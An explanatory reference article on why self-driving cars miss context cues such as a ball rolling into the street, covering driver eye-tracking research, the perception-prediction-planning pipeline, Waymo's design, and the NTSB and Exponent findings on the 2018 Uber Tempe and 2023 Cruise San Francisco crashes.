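# How self-driving cars miss context that human drivers notice

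## How drivers read a street, and what a self-driving car records of it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits, with no human driver needed. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States, and other companies are developing or operating their own systems. Traffic law determines much of what such a car must do. It sets who goes first at a junction, what a red light means and how fast a vehicle may travel. Human drivers also respond to context cues, which are things in or around the road that change what a driver should expect or do but are not themselves obstacles in the vehicle's path. Examples are a queue of cars outside a school and a police car weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back.

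Automated systems have sometimes missed such cues, misread them or given them too little weight. Most of the documented cases involve Waymo, but it also has the largest fleet, so the number of cases does not show how its cars compare with its competitors' cars.

Experienced drivers practise hazard anticipation, which means slowing, looking or moving over for a danger that is not yet visible. For example, a ball rolls into a residential street from between two parked cars. The ball is harmless, but the driver infers that a child probably threw or kicked it and will probably come after it, through the same gap or one close by, watching the ball instead of the traffic. The parked cars may hide the child until the child is almost in the lane. So the driver comes off the accelerator, moves away from the parked cars if the other lane is free, and keeps watching the gap after the ball has gone.

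A car that has already slowed when a child steps out needs much less distance to stop. At speed v, the stopping distance is v × t + v² / 2a, where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14.5 metres at 25 mph and about 6.5 at 15 mph. If the child steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, while the faster one hits the child at about 18 mph. Quicker reactions shorten only the first term, so even with no delay the faster car would need about 9 metres.

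### How often human drivers anticipate

*The Use of Eye Movements to Evaluate the Effects of Driver Age* (Pradhan, Hammel and colleagues, 2003) measured how often people look for a danger they cannot see. In a simulator, 72 drivers sat in a real Saturn sedan facing three screens, each wearing a head-mounted eye tracker. A third were 16 or 17 and in their first six months of driving, a third were 19 to 29, and a third were 60 to 75. Each driver followed a lead car through 16 risky scenes.

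In the scene most like the rolling ball, a truck stood at the side of the road just before a marked crosswalk and hid anyone stepping out in front of it. Pradhan and colleagues noted whether the driver looked towards the front edge of the truck, where a pedestrian would appear. They never let a pedestrian or any other danger appear, because drivers who had met one would have been on their guard for the rest of the session. They reported six of the scenes in detail, using seven measures in total. The table gives five of these measures and the overall result.

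| Scene, and what the researchers counted | Novices, 16–17 | Ages 19–29 | Ages 60–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck parked before a crosswalk: look past its front edge | 9.5% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| Truck waiting to turn left and hiding oncoming traffic: look past its edge | 4.5% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Own left turn, with an oncoming truck hiding traffic: look past its edge | 13.6% | 35.0% | 70.0% |
| Visible pedestrian who will make the car ahead brake: look at the pedestrian | 42.9% | 52.4% | 89.5% |
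| Sidewalk behind a high hedge: stop at the stop line | 45.5% | 59.1% | 95.7% |
| All seven measures together | 26% | 40% | 70% |

Across the seven measures combined, each age group differed significantly from the other two. In the crosswalk scene alone, only the gap between the novices and the oldest drivers was statistically significant. Many drivers in that scene never looked where a pedestrian would have emerged, including 71% of those in their twenties and 43% of the oldest group. The oldest drivers' lead may not come entirely from experience. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that these drivers scan more to make up for weaker vision and slower reactions, since their fatality rate is almost the same as that of drivers aged 20 to 25. Glances are also an imperfect measure of understanding, because a driver may look at the edge of a truck without recognizing the risk.

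Other work supports the broad finding but also qualifies it. *Self-explaining roads*, a review of visual research on road design, describes a study in which people watched films of traffic. All the drivers looked at conspicuous objects, but only the experienced ones looked at inconspicuous things that mattered for driving. However, *The Role of Eye Tracking Technology in Assessing Older Driver Safety* cites a meta-analysis that found only one reliable difference in how novices search a scene, which is that they scan less widely from side to side. The skill does seem to matter for crashes. *HazAPP*, the protocol for a trial of coaching parents who teach teenagers to drive, cites research that attributes more than 45% of novice crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard, and notes that teenage crashes fall by 40% over the first 18 months of driving. Better anticipation cannot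 account for all of that fall, since new drivers learn much else in that time.

### The same street inside an automated driving system

Engineers often use the example of the rolling ball too. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it to argue that the main obstacle for automated driving is moving from seeing to reasoning, though it does not claim that perception is fully solved. The survey describes the traditional autonomous driving system as a chain of four modules (perception, prediction, planning and control) and says that significant information is lost between one module and the next. It argues for a different design and uses the ball as an illustration, without testing how any particular car responds to one. The example can still help show where information could be lost between the modules.

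A self-driving car's record of a street begins with its sensors. A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) notes that lidar typically reaches only 50 to 150 metres and returns sparse points, and that radar reaches further but returns even fewer. None of the three can see through a parked car. Even so, the raw sensor data is the most detailed record the car has of the street. The camera images include the ball, as well as a scooter lying on the grass and a pair of small shoes visible under a bumper, if they are there.

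Perception software then groups the measurements into objects and gives each one a class, a position and a size. Companies publish little about the exact classes in their production cars, so research datasets offer the clearest view of this step. One of them, nuScenes, contains 1,000 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its annotators distinguished 23 classes of object, with separate labels for adults, children, police officers and construction workers. For the detection contest that accompanied the dataset, Caesar and colleagues merged those four into a single class, "pedestrian". Some classes had only a handful of examples, so they removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, including animals, debris, strollers, wheelchairs, ambulances and police vehicles.

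Even the original 23 nuScenes classes don't include a separate one for balls. Software built for this contest would report the child as a pedestrian once the child was in view, but it wouldn't have been trained to report the ball. nuScenes is a benchmark from 2019, and a production car may well use finer classes. The problem extends beyond nuScenes, though, because machine-learned software does best on what is common in its training data, and many of the things that change a human driver's expectations are rare there.

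The system places the objects it detects on a map. Waymo calls its detailed maps a "prior", meaning information the car has before its sensors take any readings, and says they let the onboard computer devote more of its processing to whatever is new or moving. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a Waymo dataset for prediction research, with more than 100,000 scenes from six American cities. Its map features are lane centres and boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, and the dataset also records the state of the traffic lights. None of this shows which streets children play on or when a school lets out.

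Prediction is the part of an ADS that estimates where each detected road user will go in the next few seconds. In the dataset of Ettinger and colleagues, each road user is classed as a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist and represented by a series of records, ten per second. Each record gives the centre of a box, its length, width and height, the direction it faces and its velocity. From about one second of these records, a model has to forecast the next eight seconds. For the street with the ball, its input would be two stationary "vehicle" boxes and perhaps some moving traffic. The ball belongs to none of the three classes, and there is no record of a child because no sensor has detected one yet. One of the dataset's scores measures how often a predicted path runs into another object, but it includes only objects that were visible when the forecast began or whose paths the model was also predicting,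 so a model is not penalized on that score for failing to represent what may be behind the parked cars.

Planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering and braking. A planner can allow for hidden people even when no ball appears. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments for Automated Vehicle* (2023) deals with an automated vehicle passing close to large parked vehicles. Each parked vehicle hides a space from the sensors, and even a small space can conceal a child. A young child who doesn't know the rules may step out even though the passing traffic has the right of way.

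*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which also uses the example of a child behind a parked car, explains that a car drives over-defensively and unnaturally if it assumes that every concealed space holds the most dangerous possible road user. The paper instead defines some behaviour as unreasonable, lets the car assume that it will not happen, and has the car plan for the worst of what remains. On a street lined with parked cars, a great deal then depends on which behaviour counts as unreasonable. Context cues also help here, because a driver who slowed to walking pace at every gap would hold up the whole street. Most drivers therefore slow a little in general and a lot when something, such as a ball, draws attention to one gap.

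Researchers have built planners that use a cue of this sort. *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019) simulates an automated car travelling beside a human-driven one towards a place where a pedestrian may be crossing. Only the human driver has a clear view, so the planner uses the human's driving to revise its estimate of whether someone is there. When a pedestrian was crossing, the car prepared to stop before the person was visible to it, while a car with a more aggressive planner braked hard on detecting the pedestrian and still failed to yield. When the pedestrian was not crossing, a car with a conservative planner slowed even though the human driver beside it did not. The result shows that software can act on indirect evidence of a hidden person, but it comes from a simulation, and the researchers had chosen the link between the evidence and the danger beforehand.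 Each of the other cues that drivers learn over the years, such as a rolling ball, would need its own link.

### What a labelled box leaves out

A box with a class and a speed is a useful summary because it is compact, engineers can check it, and they can rearrange boxes to create new test scenes. But it leaves out details that matter at the kerb. Three children of the same height might be standing still there, one holding a parent's hand, one looking at a phone, and one leaning forward with eyes on a ball in the road. In the format of Ettinger and colleagues, their records would be practically identical, apart from the direction of the box.

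Waymo researchers Mu, Ji and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *MoST*. They write that prediction models given only boxes, road maps and traffic lights miss context such as poor road conditions, and that a pedestrian's posture and gaze are better clues to the next movement than a box. They kept the boxes and added information from the camera images and lidar data. Their software divides the scene into patches of ground, detected road users, and everything else that sticks up from the ground, then summarizes each piece's appearance in the images and its shape in the lidar data. The summaries are strings of numbers that neural networks have learned to produce, and the prediction model receives a few hundred of them. The third group matters most for the ball because it includes objects of no known class and objects that a detector would have discarded for low confidence.

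The extra information reduced forecasting error by 10.3% relative to the earlier model on one standard measure, the average distance between a road user's true path and the closest of the model's forecasts. This is solid evidence that the boxes had left out something useful, but weaker evidence about cues like the ball. The figure is an average over a whole benchmark, and a model can improve it a good deal by better predicting which way ordinary pedestrians are about to walk.

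### Systems trained end to end

Some developers have gone further and removed the fixed boundaries between modules. In an end-to-end system, one neural network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands or a path. Engineers train the whole network at once on examples of good driving, and the training determines which features of the images matter. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that take this approach. Engineers don't have to decide in advance whether to define a class for balls. If the human drivers in the training data slowed down for balls, the network could in principle learn to do the same.

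Whether an end-to-end network learns to respond to a cue such as a ball rolling into the street depends on its training data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that vehicles mostly drive straight ahead at constant speed, so they had to search their recordings for interesting moments. A ball followed by a child is a long-tail scene, one of the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common. A network may have been trained on few examples of it, or none. End-to-end training therefore removes a step at which the cue was bound to be lost, but it does not ensure that the cue affects the driving. It also makes that effect harder to check, because, as Mu and colleagues observe, the intermediate stages of a fully end-to-end system are far more difficult to inspect and validate than a list of boxes marking detected objects.

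Waymo uses a mixture, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects and produce learned summaries of the kind that Mu and colleagues used. A slower component, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, for instance judging that a clear lane past a burning vehicle is still a bad route. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car. During training, corrections pass back through all three components, as in an end-to-end system. A separate layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

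A present-day Waymo car therefore works from more than boxes. Its learned summaries could include the ball, the posture of a child or the shoes under the bumper, but an outsider cannot tell whether they did on a given day. The checking layer offers limited help when such clues are missed, because a path past a row of parked cars at a legal speed, with nobody in view, breaks no traffic law and collides with no known object.

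Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, on why the fast component exists. His example is an object that appears from behind a parked car, when "milliseconds really matter". By then, the car has either anticipated the object or failed to. It would have to interpret the ball earlier, using the learned summaries or the vision-language model, which Waymo describes as too slow for real-time control.

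All these accounts of Waymo's design come from Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the argument. The company told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation, and Axios treated the statement partly as a boast.

### Where the system may drive, and what it does when it is stuck

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which an automated driving system is designed to operate. A robotaxi service might cover the mapped streets of one city in dry weather and rain, but exclude snow. The street with the ball is inside that domain both on a quiet Sunday morning and at the end of the school day, because a domain defined by roads and weather leaves out most of what a driver learns from context cues.

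In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives advice or information to a driverless vehicle, which still does the driving itself. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car cannot predict whether the van is about to move. The car sends its camera images to a human assistant, who replies that it may pass on the left, and the car then plans and drives that path. This works when the car is stopped and has time to wait. It cannot help with a child who will be in the road a second from now, and it depends on the car detecting that something is wrong.

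When an ADS cannot continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. For example, a car whose lidar fails might pull over to the kerb and switch on its hazard lights. The stop is meant to minimize risk, but whether it does depends on where the car stops. A stop that is safe on a wide, empty street can be a serious nuisance in front of a fire station, and the system needs context to tell the two places apart.

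A functional insufficiency is a danger that arises because a system working as designed cannot handle a situation. It differs from a fault, such as a dead camera, where a part has broken. For example, a car has a functional insufficiency if every sensor works and the software runs as written, but the car still passes the gap at 25 mph because nothing in the design connects a ball with a child. The car's self-checks will not detect a problem, and every car running the same software will do the same thing the next time.

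### Undetected, misunderstood or outweighed

A car may keep its speed past the ball for any of three reasons, and each case in the later sections depends on which one applies. The distinction between them is this reference's own, not an industry standard.

The car may not detect the cue. The ball may be small and low, the lidar may return too few points from it, or the perception software may discard it as noise. Later parts of the system then receive no information about the ball.

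The system may detect the cue but misunderstand it. It records a small object leaving the lane and correctly predicts that the car will not hit it, but infers nothing about a child. Here, "understanding" the cue means representing what it implies, such as a higher probability that a person will come out of that gap, whether or not the software experiences anything.

The system may also interpret a cue correctly but give more weight to other aims. It raises its estimate of the probability that a child is present, but the planner weighs this against delay, the discomfort of hard braking and the risk of being hit from behind, and keeps the car's speed unchanged. The opposite error is the over-defensive driving that the 2017 formal model is designed to avoid.

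Human drivers fail in the same three ways. They don't look, they look but infer nothing, or they know a child may appear but don't slow down because they are late for work. The eye tracker that Pradhan and colleagues used could detect only the failure to look.

If the car fails to detect a cue, it needs better sensors or better detection. If it detects the cue but misunderstands it, it needs richer information and different training. If it understands the cue but other considerations outweigh it, developers need to change how the planner weighs caution against progress. Outside observers often can't tell which remedy a case needs. A bystander's video of a car passing the ball at a steady 25 mph would look the same in all three cases, and only the vehicle's logs, or the developer's account of them, could show which failure occurred.

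## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: from a misread scene to a wrong manoeuvre

Two older crashes show how a wrong estimate passes from one part of an automated driving system to the next. Investigators had the vehicles' logs and published much of what they found, so readers can follow what the software recorded at intervals of a fraction of a second. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Both systems are long out of date, so the crashes cannot show how current cars perform.

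The evidence on Tempe comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The evidence on San Francisco is less independent because it comes from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) blacked out much of the detail about its software before filing Exponent's report with California's utilities regulator. Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee that the data were complete.

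### Tempe: what the software recorded

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental ADS and put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m. the car was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was walking across the road from the median on the car's left, with no crosswalk at that spot. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows the NTSB's reconstruction from that moment on.

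| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Continued |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Along the left lane and stationary, by turns | Planned to slow gently for a right turn ahead |
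| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car | Continued |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Registered an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Sounded an alert and began a plan for a gradual slowdown |
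| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | None recorded | The operator turned the wheel, which switched the ADS off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly before then, mostly for a planned right turn at the next junction. The sensors had tracked her throughout, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

### How each new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane.

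Calculating an object's velocity requires its position at two or more known times. Going by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, Herzberg walked at roughly 5 feet per second, so every half second she moved about two and a half feet towards the car's lane. Extending a straight line through almost any two of her positions would have predicted the crash.

But the software discarded the tracking history whenever the class changed. With only one position left, it could not calculate a velocity, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the next few readings kept the same class, the history built up again and the software used the goal assigned to that class to predict the object's path. For a "vehicle" or a "bicycle" in the left lane, that goal was to continue along the lane. The predictions therefore alternated between a stationary object and one travelling alongside the car.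 Each would have been reasonable for a different object, but neither placed the object in the right-hand lane.

The software had only four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and other. A person walking with a bicycle fits none of them neatly, which probably helps to explain why the label kept changing. The NTSB puts more emphasis on the design, which made no allowance for jaywalkers and assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted from her velocity that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian. It assigned no goals to objects classed as "other" and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

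Even a correct prediction as late as 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label first became "bicycle", would probably have let the car stop just in time. The car was then about 160 feet away. It needed about 140 feet to stop, even though Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and made the car build up to that gradually, over about 1.4 seconds. (Both distances are calculated from the speeds in the table.)

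The site also had cues that people might cross there. Brick paving on the median formed an X that looked like a footpath, and four signs there told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. A driver might infer from the signs that people crossed there anyway. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included dummies that crossed in front of the car. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company's prediction software left out jaywalking, even though its staff knew it was common.

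An unstable label is also informative. A driver who can't make out a shape in the road will usually slow down until it becomes clear. In Uber's system, a change of label made slowing less likely, because it removed the evidence that the object was moving.

### One second without braking

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder or more abruptly than its limits allowed. It designed the ADS to withhold emergency braking for one second in such situations, a delay it called action suppression. During that second, the ADS checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

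Uber's reason for this was that its developmental system raised false alarms, and a car that brakes violently for nothing may cause a crash behind it. The NTSB's timeline shows that the delay was harmful when the alarm was real. Once the second had passed, the ADS would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact speed. So the system first misclassified what it had detected, and after it recognised the danger, its design gave more weight to the risk of a false alarm.

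Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably somewhat overstates the system's performance.

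### The operator, and what Uber changed

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB analysed video from a camera facing her and found that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. In a reconstruction at the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

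The NTSB also listed Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. People who supervise automation that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, and Uber had done little to counter this. In late 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its cameras could have shown operators using their phones, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited Arizona's light oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine. The software's errors are still instructive despite the operator's inattention, because Uber had put the operator there expecting the software to fail, and a car without a driver would have had no one to correct it.

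Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and later closed its Tempe operation. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed each of the design choices described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the ADS brake hard even when this could only reduce the force of a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It put two people in each car again and installed a system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. In Uber's own simulation, the new software classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Because the engineers had been fixing that very case, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unexpected ones.

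By late 2019 Uber had confined its testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

### San Francisco: a crash in the next lane

Cruise's car had no one in it. At about 9:29 p.m. it was waiting at a red light to enter 5th Street, in the right-hand lane, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. The light turned green and both cars set off. On the far side of the junction, a woman started to cross against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The video shows her waving, possibly at the oncoming drivers, without looking towards the Nissan.

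Up to this point the Cruise car's perception had worked well. It had tracked her, correctly labelled as a pedestrian, for more than half a minute. It also correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a critique by a Carnegie Mellon University engineer, objects that the car meanwhile sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph with a person in front of it. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or otherwise safeguard the person.

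About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its forecasts for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. Exponent found that the planner checked whether either forecast crossed the Cruise car's intended path, which neither did, but did not consider whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. Many drivers would see a person standing in the next lane with a car heading towards her as a strong warning, because she may run back the way she came or the other car may swerve. The Cruise car moved slightly to the right in its lane, possibly because of her, and kept accelerating.

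The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It carried her on its bonnet and roof for more than a second and a half, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car was doing 17.6 mph when the Nissan struck her, and within a second it was tracking her only intermittently. She landed 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car didn't send its first braking command until about half a second after she landed, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

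Exponent judged that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's crash, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. A driver surprised at night needs two to three seconds to respond, then another second or so to stop. Yet Exponent also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and the Nissan had struck her more than two seconds before that. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and Cruise blacked out part of the supporting analysis. The car would have had some time to spare only if it had treated the crash beside it as a warning instead of waiting until she landed. Exponent listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

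Cruise's staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to have kept track of her, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical" in their defence. They were right that a car rarely throws a pedestrian into the next lane. Koopman answers that an ADS needed only to register that it had been tracking a person, that a car had hit her a few feet away, and that she had then disappeared from its records. It could do this without foreseeing her exact trajectory, and the sensible assumption would then be that she was still nearby. The car eventually braked because its sensors detected something in the road, but by then it no longer had a stable record of a person.

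### Why pulling over increased the danger

After a collision, the Cruise software classified the impact and selected a response based in particular on whether the object was large, such as a vehicle, and which side of the car it had hit (front, rear, left or right). It determined the side from the object's last tracked position. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the relevant lidar sensors detected only a raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore recorded a collision on the side of the car, although she had hit the front bumper and the left front wheel had then run over her.

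If the software had classified the crash as a frontal collision with the pedestrian, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Because it classified the crash as a side impact, it had the car pull over to the outermost lane and stop there. This was Cruise's way of reaching a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a light scrape, since a car stopped in a live lane may cause a second crash. Cruise also had reason to favour it because San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that its cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews.

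The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But an edge of that lane was mislabelled on the car's map, so the software rejected the position. About a twentieth of a second later, the car moved off with the pedestrian underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

The manoeuvre was dangerous because its benefit depended on something the software had got wrong. Suppose p is the probability that someone is under the car, H is the harm of dragging that person, and C is the harm of blocking the lane for a few minutes. Ignoring other risks, moving off is justified only if p × H is smaller than (1 − p) × C. Since H may be a death and C is usually a delay, even a small p is a reason to stay still. Once the software had recorded a side impact, however, it selected the manoeuvre as if that record were certain.

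The parallel with Tempe is close but not exact. Uber's software lost track of Herzberg's movement because it kept reclassifying her. Exponent found that unstable classification did not contribute to the dragging, because Cruise's collision software treated every object as a possible person unless it was large or a vehicle. Cruise had in effect protected this part of its system against Uber's kind of mistake, but an inaccurate position led to the error instead. In both cases, the software could not adequately represent the scene. Uber's had no goal to assign to someone crossing mid-block, and Cruise's could record a collision on any of the car's four sides but not a person trapped beneath it. Both systems misjudged the situation and then took a default action designed for a more ordinary one, which was to wait in Uber's case and to drive to the kerb in Cruise's.

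The Cruise car stopped early only because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement and the left front wheel spun. The resulting mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded mode meant for malfunctions. It came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her, having dragged her about 20 feet. By Koopman's reading of the reports, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

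Remote assistance staff in Arizona could not help because the car did not wait for them and was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit someone, and no longer has a record of where that person is, should not move again without a human's approval. That rule would sometimes leave cars blocking a road after trivial bumps, but here a wait of even a few seconds would have let the staff see the video. Exponent compared the car with human drivers and concluded that an alert driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking, which supports Koopman's argument. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, which makes the dragging a functional insufficiency.

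### What Cruise withheld, and what it changed

On the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, the company's representatives then met officials and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show it by playing the full video, but poor internet connections disrupted playback in three of the meetings. The firm criticized Cruise's leaders severely but did not find that they had intended to deceive regulators. The firm itself had an interest in the matter. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that its clients included General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

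California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because, as Cruise acknowledged, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. On 7 November Cruise filed a software recall of 950 vehicles, reporting a safety defect to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and fixing it with a software update. According to NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should stay still, for instance when a pedestrian is low on the ground. Cruise stated that with the update its car would have remained stationary on 2 October. As Cruise described it, the recall addressed the movement after the impact but not the planner's failure to infer anything from a crash in the next lane.

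Cruise paused driverless rides in every city where it operated (Michigan Public, 2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

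## Yielding, gestures and bystanders on city streets

Crashes like those in Tempe and San Francisco are rare, but many times a day a city driver faces the smaller problem of agreeing with someone else on who goes first. Traffic law settles only part of this. At an American four-way stop, the first vehicle to arrive should go first, but two drivers may disagree about who that was. That rule doesn't help with a family standing at the kerb who may or may not want to cross. People mostly settle these cases by watching how the others move.

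Koopman, the engineer who criticized Cruise's car, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that a driver who rolls forward at a stop sign is eager to go, while one who stops five feet short of the line has shown everyone else that he has seen them. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, lists five elements of movement that road users combine to signal to each other: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. For instance, a driver who slows early and leaves a gap is offering it to another driver, who accepts by moving into it.

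A car sends signals through its movement whether or not its designers intended them. If it slows near a pedestrian only because its software is uncertain, the pedestrian will probably think it is giving way. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a 2022 review, describes traffic as a feedback loop in which each road user responds to the others and so changes what they do next. This makes other people's paths harder to predict, since the car's own hesitation alters them.

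A wrong guess about who will yield can cause a crash. An essay in Quartz cites an early crash in Mountain View, California, in which a Google car wrongly predicted that a bus driver would let it go first. The essay is by a co-founder of a company that makes software for self-driving cars. He also filmed a quiet junction near Harvard and counted more than 45 occasions in 30 seconds when one person judged what another was thinking. He had a commercial reason to count generously, but even half that number would mean that people make these judgments often.

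### The Halting Problem

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, and his co-authors Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied what happens when these signals go wrong. Companies keep most of their data on road performance secret, so the researchers turned to YouTube. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

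The researchers studied fewer cases in more detail. In this kind of video analysis, they replay a few seconds many times, write down each movement in order, and treat each person's next action as evidence of how that person understood the previous movement.

One clip shows a family of four waiting at the kerb to cross a residential street in the United States, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. The car stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. It moves off just as the family start to walk, so they jump back onto the sidewalk. The passenger in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

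The family took the car's slowing as an offer and declined it. When the car stopped anyway and stayed there, they took this as a firmer offer and accepted. Brown concludes that the car did not understand the signals. That is the most likely explanation, but the clip cannot rule out that the software failed to detect the waving, or interpreted it correctly and still gave more weight to stopping for people near the road.

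*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) summarizes another pattern from the earlier study, this one involving two vehicles. A self-driving car seems to be waiting for another car, whose driver eventually decides to go. Just as that driver moves, the self-driving car moves too. Both may then stop, and it is still unclear who is supposed to go first. Brown's videos also show self-driving cars halting in ordinary situations, such as when a driver is slow to enter a four-way stop or a traffic cone is slightly out of place.

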